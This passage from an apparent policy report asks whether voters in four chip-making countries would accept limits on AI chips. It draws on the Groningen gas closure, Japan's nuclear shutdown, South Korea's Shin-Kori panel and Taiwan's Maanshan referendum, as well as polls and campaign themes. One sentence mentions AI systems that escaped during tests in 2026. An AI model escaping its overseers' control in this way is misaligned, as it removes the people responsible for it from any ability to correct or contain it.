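Losses in the chip industry would also be very uneven. With an average loss of NT$28,000, an engineer in Hsinchu could lose a whole salary while a teacher in Taitung notices nothing. Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017), in *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, argue that the cost to a person's own industry helps explain whether they support climate policy. People outside the industry may also object if they think a few towns are bearing the losses for everyone's safety. *Limiting support for environmental policies* found, in American experiments on a carbon tax, that unfairness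 was a greater obstacle than cost.

Savers in Taiwan could see the loss in share prices on the day a limit was announced, because TSMC accounts for more than a third of the stock market's value. Dutch pension funds invest around the world, so a drop in ASML's shares would matter much less to them.

The indirect route therefore probably makes the cost penalty smaller among the public as a whole and larger among people who work in the industry or own its shares. The size of the penalty also depends partly on politicians. The household figure is easy to calculate, so an opposition party could choose assumptions that make it as large as possible and print it on a leaflet. The government could reply with its own estimate, and in the Netherlands an honest one might be low enough to help the government's case.

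## When voters in these countries accepted costly limits on an industry

In 2018 the Dutch government decided to close one of the world's largest gas fields while it still held gas worth about €70 billion. Most Dutch people wanted extraction to end. Japan gave up nearly all its nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster, and for about a decade opponents of restarting the reactors outnumbered supporters. In both countries people had seen the industry do serious damage. South Korea and Taiwan had suffered no comparable disaster, and when people there voted on giving up nuclear plants, they mostly voted against it.

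AI has not yet done visible damage of this kind in any of the four places, and there is little sign that AI as an issue decides elections.

### The Netherlands: the Groningen gas field

The Groningen gas field began producing in 1963 and earned the Netherlands more than €363 billion over sixty years, according to *Groningers before Gas*, from the Parliamentary Committee of Inquiry into Natural Gas Extraction in Groningen. By early 2023 it had caused 1,594 earthquakes. After an earthquake shook Assen in 1986, local geographer Meent van der Sluis blamed gas extraction. A spokesman for NAM, the Shell and ExxonMobil joint venture that ran the field, called this a fairy tale, but NAM accepted the connection in 1993. In August 2012 a magnitude 3.6 earthquake at Huizinge sent people running from their homes, and damage claims rose from tens or hundreds a year to thousands.

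Residents of the province turned further against gas extraction as the earthquakes continued. In 2014 the University of Groningen found that they saw no need to stop drilling altogether, as long as the risk fell and the damage to their homes was dealt with. The university questioned 349 randomly selected residents in early 2018, and its *Acceptance gas extractions continues to diminish* (2018) reports that people had become steadily more convinced that extraction should be reduced.

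Most Dutch people wanted gas extraction in Groningen to stop, though only about one in thirty lives there. In June and July 2016, the polling firm I&O Research surveyed 1,500 adults from two online panels for Milieudefensie, an environmental group. Kanne and Versteeg (2016), in *Opiniepeiling Gaswinning en gasgebruik*, report that 73% wanted the government to stop the extraction. Support rose to 85% after respondents read a short text about the state's gas revenue, the earthquakes and climate change. It rose even though the text mentioned hundreds of billions of euros in revenue. But the text gave no cost per household, the figure that lowered support in the climate experiments.

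When pollsters offered a choice of speeds, only 22% chose to stop gas extraction as soon as possible, while 60% preferred to wind it down over the coming years. About half also agreed that the Netherlands should carry on extracting gas and make buildings in Groningen earthquake-resistant, so at least three in ten must have agreed with this while also choosing one of the two options for ending extraction.

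A magnitude 3.4 earthquake at Zeerijp in January 2018 prompted the cabinet to decide to end gas extraction completely. The mining regulator had advised only a cut, from a permitted 21.6 billion cubic metres a year to 12 billion. The cabinet's letter to parliament, *Gaswinning* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy, 2018), calls the economic and financial consequences secondary. The courts had added to the pressure. The Council of State annulled earlier extraction decisions in 2015, and in 2017 a court called for an investigation into whether NAM's staff were criminally liable.

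In a second letter that July, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs and Climate Policy estimated that 450 billion cubic metres of gas would stay in the ground. At the price it assumed, the gas was worth about €70 billion, or almost €9,000 per household. If a limit on AI chips cut ASML's annual sales by a tenth of their 2024 level, the company would take 25 years to lose that much in sales. The €70 billion is the sales value before costs, and the gas would have taken many years to sell.

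Other costs were easier to notice. Gas users had to pay higher transport charges to fund a €500 million nitrogen plant, which lets Dutch boilers burn gas from other fields. The government asked 170 large industrial users to switch to other sources, partly at their own expense. NAM promised €500 million for the region's future but could deduct this from its profits, so the state lost €365 million in revenue and the companies' net cost was €135 million. In the same agreement, Shell and ExxonMobil dropped any claim for the unsold gas. According to Reuters' *Dutch lawmakers indicate support to permanently shutter Groningen gas wells*, both companies later asked an arbitration court whether the state should compensate them.

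The decision survived the 2022 energy crisis, when European gas prices peaked at more than ten times what the ministry had assumed. The cabinet kept extraction at a minimum, though it sealed no wells that year because of the uncertain geopolitical situation (Government of the Netherlands' *Groningen gas field on the back burner in October*, 2022). Production ended in October 2023. The following March, 146 of 150 MPs voted to make the closure permanent (Dutch News' *Fury as right wing senators delay vote on ending Groningen gas*, 2024). Several parties in the Senate were worried about energy supply, but they delayed the law by only two weeks (Dutch News' *Senate votes to end gas drilling in Groningen this year*, 2024).

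Public support for sealing the field has since weakened. NL Times' *Majority in Netherlands supports keeping Groningen gas wells* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey, taken during another energy crisis, in which 60% wanted to keep wells available for emergencies. Even in Groningen, 44% saw the remaining gas as a strategic reserve and 38% did not. People who want a reserve don't necessarily want regular production back. The right-wing party JA21 had announced a bill to keep the wells available a month before the survey, but the government stuck to permanent closure.

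### Japan: nuclear power after Fukushima

Before March 2011, 54 reactors supplied roughly 30% of Japan's electricity. That month, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and around 150,000 people had to leave their homes (The Star, *Embracing a nuclear-powered future*, 2026). Nobody asked voters whether to close the other plants. Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months, and after the disaster the authorities let hardly any restart. Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015.

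Utilities burned imported gas, oil and coal instead. The industry ministry put the extra fuel cost at about ¥3.6 trillion for the 2013 financial year, roughly ¥28,000 per person or 0.7% of GDP. Japanese households saw the cost directly, because their electricity became about a quarter more expensive between 2010 and 2014. By comparison, Taiwan would lose about 1% of GDP if a limit on AI chips cut its chip exports by a tenth.

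The next table shows how opinion on restarting reactors changed. The figures come from World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts*, The Japan Times (2022), Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) and NAMPA's *Over Half of Japanese Support Restarting Nuclear Power Plants* (2026).

| Date | Pollster | For restarts | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
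| 2013 to 2021 | Asahi Shimbun, yearly | about 30% | 50–60% |
| 2022 | Asahi Shimbun | 38% | 47% |
| March 2022 | Nikkei | 53% | 38% |
| February 2023 | Asahi Shimbun, 1,181 people by telephone | 51% | 42% |
| December 2025 | Jiji Press | 45% | 26% |
| February 2026 | Asahi Shimbun | 51% | 35% |

Nikkei asked whether reactors should restart "if safety can be ensured", which may explain part of its higher figure in 2022. Asahi's series still shows a large change, which came after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy prices. In the 2023 survey, 81% said energy costs had become a greater burden on them. Opposition to restarts had lasted through years of high fuel imports, so cost alone did not end it quickly. Memories of the disaster may have had to fade first. In February 2026, support was highest, at 66%, among people aged 18 to 29, who were at most 14 at the time of the disaster.

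Many opponents seem to have become unsure instead of changing sides. Support was 51% in both 2023 and 2026, but opposition fell by seven points. *Report on the Results of the Public Opinion Survey on Nuclear Energy* (Nagata, 2026) reports that about a third of respondents in the 2024 financial year did not know what they thought of future nuclear use, the highest share recorded in that survey.

Opposition to nuclear power also had less effect on elections than the polls suggested. In December 2012, 21 months after the meltdowns, voters gave a landslide to the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the major party friendliest to the industry. The Tomorrow Party, which had made ending nuclear power its main promise, fell from 61 seats to nine. The outgoing government had decided to phase out nuclear energy, and the LDP reversed this in 2014. But by March 2026 only 15 of the 33 operable reactors were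 back in service. *Japan to restart world's largest nuclear power plant* (Oelofse, 2025) describes protesters in Niigata trying to stop another restart in December 2025.

### South Korea: the Shin-Kori reactors

Moon Jae-in became South Korea's president in May 2017 after pledging to stop work on two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A magnitude 5.8 earthquake in the region had frightened people the previous September, and a government study had found four active faults within 40 kilometres of the site (The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate*, 2017). But builders had already completed 28.8% of the project, and stopping it would have hurt the local economy (*Approaches to Address Increasing Complexity of Sustainability Challenges in East Asia*, 2018). Moon suspended construction and asked a panel of citizens what to do.

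A committee first surveyed about 20,000 people by telephone and found that 37% wanted to finish the reactors, 28% wanted to stop, and the rest had not decided. It then invited 500 people to join the panel. They received a 70-page book in which each side wrote a chapter making its own case, according to Participedia. After a month of study and a final three-day meeting, 471 members voted. *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead* (Jung, 2017) reports that 59.5% chose to resume construction and 40.5% to stop, a 19-point lead with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Panel members gave a stable power supply as a main reason, according to VnExpress' *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*.

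Money probably mattered too. The operator expected the three-month suspension alone to cost it about 100 billion won ($88 million), according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*, and the project had already cost around 1.6 trillion won.

But when the panel was asked about nuclear power in general, 53% wanted South Korea to reduce it. Many members, then, would limit an industry in future but would not scrap something half-built. If South Koreans think about chips in the same way, they would accept a freeze on output more readily than an agreement that left the new plants in Yongin unfinished. However, a freeze agreed soon might also leave those plants unfinished, because they would not yet be producing anything.

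### Taiwan: the Maanshan plant

The DPP won power in 2016 with a plan for a "nuclear-free" Taiwan and then closed each reactor when its 40-year licence expired. In November 2018, 59% of voters backed a proposal to remove the 2025 deadline for ending nuclear power from the law. The policy nevertheless remained in effect, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Taiwan, China*. But three years later a narrow majority voted against reviving an unfinished fourth plant.

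Taiwan's last reactor, Maanshan 2, supplied about 3% of the island's electricity and closed on 17 May 2025 (World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold*). According to the Taipei Times (2025), the closure added to concern about imported fuel, which Taiwan's homes, factories and chip industry depend on. The Taiwan People's Party proposed a referendum on reopening the plant, and the KMT supported it.

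On 23 August 2025, 4.34 million people voted to reopen Taiwan's third nuclear power plant and 1.51 million voted against, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan nuclear referendum fails despite majority support* (2025). The proposal failed despite the nearly three-to-one majority because it needed about five million votes in favour, a quarter of the electorate. Turnout was just under 30%. Li, Ho and Chen, in *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan's Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*, mention voter fatigue after a major recall election less than a month before.

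The result exaggerates support for nuclear power. Opponents knew they could defeat the proposal by staying at home, so many had no reason to vote. The proposal was also to reopen the plant only after the authorities had confirmed it was safe (World Nuclear News' *Date set for Taiwan referendum on nuclear restart*), which addressed the main objection. Still, Taiwan's government kept a costly limit in place despite two referendums in which most of those who voted opposed it. President Lai Ching-te said afterwards that he understood people's wish for diverse energy sources, and in November 2025 the economics ministry said restarting two of the closed plants was feasible.

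### What changed people's minds, and whether AI has it

All four disputes concerned a specific place, and proposals such as closing the Groningen field or finishing Shin-Kori 5 and 6 were easy to understand. People in each country could also get energy from elsewhere. The cases differ most in how much harm people had seen.

| Case | Harm visible at home | Replacement or compensation | Public response |
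|---|---|---|---|
| Groningen | Earthquakes; more than 267,000 damage claims | Other gas; money for repairs and the region | Large majority for ending extraction |
| Fukushima | Meltdowns; about 150,000 people evacuated | Imported gas, oil and coal | More opposed restarts than supported them until 2022 |
| Shin-Kori | A strong earthquake nearby, but no nuclear accident | Gas and renewables planned | Panel voted to finish the reactors |
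| Maanshan | No major accident | Mostly imported gas | Most voters wanted to reopen it, but too few turned out |

These four cases suggest that harm matters more than the other two conditions, which all four met, though four cases are too few to establish a rule. People can support limits without suffering the harm themselves. In the 2016 Dutch poll, 72% of those outside Groningen who wanted to end gas extraction gave the earthquakes as a reason, though hardly any of them had felt one.

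AI risk does poorly by this standard. The AI systems that escaped during tests in 2026 did not damage homes in Veldhoven or Hsinchu. A limit on AI chips would guard against a future disaster that has no victims yet, and it would do little for people AI has already harmed, such as the victims of deepfakes in South Korea.

A serious accident could change this fast. The Huizinge earthquake turned a regional complaint into a national issue. But people might then demand action against the AI model that caused the accident, or its developer, instead of the factory that made the chips. In Groningen, the government stopped the drilling that caused the earthquakes, but the connection between a memory plant in Icheon and an AI disaster abroad would take much longer to explain. Supporters of a limit would add that waiting for an accident defeats the purpose, since they want to prevent one that nobody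 could recover from.

An agreement to limit AI chips could be as clear as the closure of a gas field if it set a numerical limit, such as last year's output. Compensation would be harder to arrange. The Dutch government set aside €22 billion over thirty years for Groningen and North Drenthe, and New Energy Coalition's *Senate approves Groningen Act* reports that this commitment is now law. That money goes to people the gas industry harmed. Other taxpayers might be more resentful of payments under a chip limit, which would go to people who lost income because a successful industry was restricted.

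#### Reasons a chip limit would be harder

When the Dutch gave up Groningen gas, the state's yearly revenue from it had already fallen from more than €12 billion in 2013 to just over €4 billion in 2016, and the gas would have run out in about twenty years anyway. Chip exports, by contrast, are growing quickly, and voters may expect them to pay for future pensions and schools.

The Dutch could also stop the earthquakes without anyone else's agreement, but a limit on AI chips depends on other countries keeping to it. NAM had nothing like TSMC's reputation as the nation's protector.

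#### Reasons it would be easier

Households would find the cost of a limit on AI chips harder to see than the cost of energy, which they buy every day. They noticed when energy became expensive, and in Japan support for nuclear reactors rose when energy bills rose. Dutch News' *Switch away from gas is good, but who picks up the bill?* (2024) describes a survey of 2,000 people in which support for sustainable energy shrank if switching to it was expensive and the government did not pay.

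When the Netherlands closed its gas field, foreign producers gained because the Dutch had to buy gas from them instead. Under a common ceiling on chips, foreign competitors would accept the same restriction. Governments could also raise the ceiling later if the danger proved smaller than they feared, whereas gas wells are hard to reopen once they have been filled with concrete.

### Whether AI decides votes

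AI ranks surprisingly high when pollsters list it as a possible concern. According to GZERO Media, just over a third of respondents to Public First's June 2026 survey of 15 countries placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. Many described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, so at least some were worried about more than their jobs.

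This is weaker evidence about voting than it looks. The one-third figure is an average that includes Japan but not the other three chip-making countries, and Japan was not among the five countries GZERO Media names as most negative about AI's effect on society. People asked about the next five years are likely to think about new technology, but they vote partly on immediate costs such as rent. Respondents could also choose several concerns without saying which would change their vote. The Japanese election of 2012 shows how much votes can differ from stated concerns, even after a nuclear disaster.

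Dutch News' *Dutch worried country is unprepared for decline of world order* (2026) reports on the Clingendael institute's latest survey of Dutch hopes and fears about the wider world. Cyberattacks on vital services came top, and 75% considered them realistic. Nearly 90% thought the growing influence of international technology companies was likely to have an impact, but expected it to be less disruptive. In a rare Dutch result on chips, almost two-thirds expected a stronger modern manufacturing industry, such as chip production, to have a positive effect. A party that proposed less chip production would be opposing something most people hope for.

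No poll covered here ranks AI against other issues for voters in South Korea or Taiwan. The latest campaigns suggest what politicians thought would win votes, though only two of the four elections were for a national parliament.

| Election | Main themes | How AI or chips came up |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, October 2025 | Housing, migration, health care | Fake images and biased chatbots |
| Japan, February 2026 | Prices, tax on food, security | AI and chips as growth industries |
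| South Korea, June 2026 (local) | Housing | Where to build chip plants |
| Taiwan, November 2026 (local) | Local government | No power over national chip policy |

AI disrupted the Dutch campaign but was not one of its main subjects. Geert Wilders, leader of the Party for Freedom, apologised after two of his MPs spread AI-generated images meant to discredit Frans Timmermans, leader of the left-wing alliance. The data protection authority warned people not to ask chatbots how to vote, because it had found their advice biased. Both episodes concerned honesty in elections, and limiting ASML's output would not have helped with either. The winning party, D66, made building homes one of its main promises.

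In Japan, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi won a very large majority after promising state support for 17 strategic industries, including AI and semiconductors. She also wants to restart more nuclear reactors. The growing electricity demand of AI data centres has become an argument for this, so AI is helping to undo the limit on nuclear power that the Fukushima disaster brought about.

Local candidates in South Korea competed for chip plants. A year earlier, in the presidential election of June 2025, both leading candidates had promised around 100 trillion won of investment in AI.

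Taiwan's November 2026 vote is the least informative of the four because it elects mayors and councillors, who cannot sign a treaty or set TSMC's output. The next presidential election is due in January 2028. A limit agreed before then could become a central issue in that election, since the parties fought bitterly over TSMC's American factories.

In the three countries where AI or chips featured in a campaign, politicians treated them mainly as sources of growth or, in the Netherlands, of false information. A government would therefore gain few votes by reducing the risk of catastrophe and could lose many by appearing to harm the chip industry.

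### Who wins when voters pay no attention

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that when voters ignore an issue, the companies it affects usually get the rules they want. So even if few people base their vote on AI, a government may not be free to negotiate a limit quietly.

Culpepper studied hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Takeover rules can decide whether thousands of people lose their jobs, but the public rarely pays attention to them. Politicians win no votes by mastering the subject, so most do not try. Managers know far more about it than ministers or MPs do and lobby hard, and legislators tend to defer to them. Culpepper thinks this expertise and deference give managers more influence than campaign donations do. On issues that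 voters care about, such as executive pay, politicians have to follow public opinion instead, as the review *Quiet politics* (2011) explains. ASML still has one of the defences that Dutch managers value. An independent foundation can buy enough special shares to block a hostile takeover.

Groningen fits this argument well. For decades, few people outside the province paid attention to the earthquakes, and NAM worked closely with the government. The parliamentary inquiry concluded that oil companies benefited from confused roles at the economics ministry, and that the parties involved deliberately limited research into the gas field. The industry's advantage weakened after 2012, when judges, frightened residents and television pictures brought the earthquakes to national attention.

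A limit on AI chips would be even more technical. Officials would need to know how many accelerators a factory can make, how easily it could switch to other products and how much a limit would cost. TSMC, SK Hynix and ASML hold most of that information. If these companies said a limit would ruin them, a minister would struggle to prove otherwise. Without public pressure, the minister might not try to.

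The export controls on ASML show that companies can also lose disputes that get little public attention, at least when the US government opposes them. When voters aren't paying attention, a government may therefore face little pressure from them but still depend on its chip firms and the US government.

Chip firms might even support a limit if they could shape it, because a freeze could raise their prices and keep out newcomers such as Rapidus. Quiet negotiations would then make an agreement more likely, but customers would pay more, and the firms would have an incentive to argue for a limit too high to do much for safety.

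A government also cannot count on public attention staying low. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, finds that quiet lobbying has survived the rise of populism. But *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to the same collection of articles, argues that no policy area is naturally quiet or prominent, and that people make it one or the other. Publicity usually hurts an unpopular industry, as it hurt NAM, but it could help a popular one. ASML's public threat to expand abroad led to the Eindhoven package within weeks. TSMC could likewise oppose a limit by telling Taiwanese voters that their government was about to weaken the silicon shield.
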